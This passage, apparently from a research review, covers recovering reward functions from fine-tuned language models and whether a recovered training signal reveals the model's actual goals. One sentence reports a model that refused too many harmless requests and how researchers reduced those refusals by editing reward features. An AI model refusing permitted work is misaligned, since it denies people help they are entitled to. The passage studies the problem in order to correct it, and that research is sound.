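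GPT-4 judged new models trained on the recovered rewards to be almost as good as the original fine-tuned models, with the new models winning 46% to 49% of comparisons. DPO, which doesn't use a separate reward, reproduced the fine-tuned model slightly better, winning 49.6% against 48.1%. But researchers can inspect and edit a separate reward. Beigi and colleagues split theirs into features and used examples of known bad behaviour to find the features responsible. In a model that refused too many harmless requests, penalising those features and retraining reduced such refusals from 23.4% to 8.2%.

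*rePIRL* (2026) attempts the harder task of learning a reward for each token from an expert model's responses. It aims to learn a reward in the same family as the one used to train the expert. Developers could then combine the learned reward with others. Even if the total reward for a response is right, they can't tell from responses alone whether it is divided among the tokens as it was in the original.

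### Training signals and goals

These papers use "reward" for different things. λ log π is just the model's log-probabilities scaled by λ. A toxicity score is a signal that developers used in training. A goal would explain how the model behaves in new situations as well as familiar ones.

The reward λ log π restates the model's policy, so an observer can't use it to predict the response to a new prompt. The prompt is part of the state, and the observer needs the model's probabilities for that prompt to calculate the reward. For the same reason, the earlier proof that an agent with this reward keeps its old policy in a new environment doesn't help the observer predict behavior in states they have never seen. A reward network does give scores for new prompts, but those scores rest on the assumption that what the network learned from other text still applies.

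Recovering the training signal doesn't show that the model has adopted it as a goal. Suppose a model trained with a toxicity classifier has only learned to avoid a list of rude words. On the training prompts, a penalty for those words and a general preference for kindness might explain its responses equally well. They would predict different replies to a prompt that invites a politely worded cruel reply. An observer could fit both rewards to the old responses, record what each predicts for the new prompt, and then test the model on it. The result could count against one of the rewards.

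Patel et al. and Beigi et al. mainly test how well their recovered rewards match known scores and train other models. Neither paper uses a recovered reward to predict the original model's choices in a setting designed to distinguish between possible goals. Patel et al. acknowledge that their data come from one task and that their reward may not capture the model's broader preferences.
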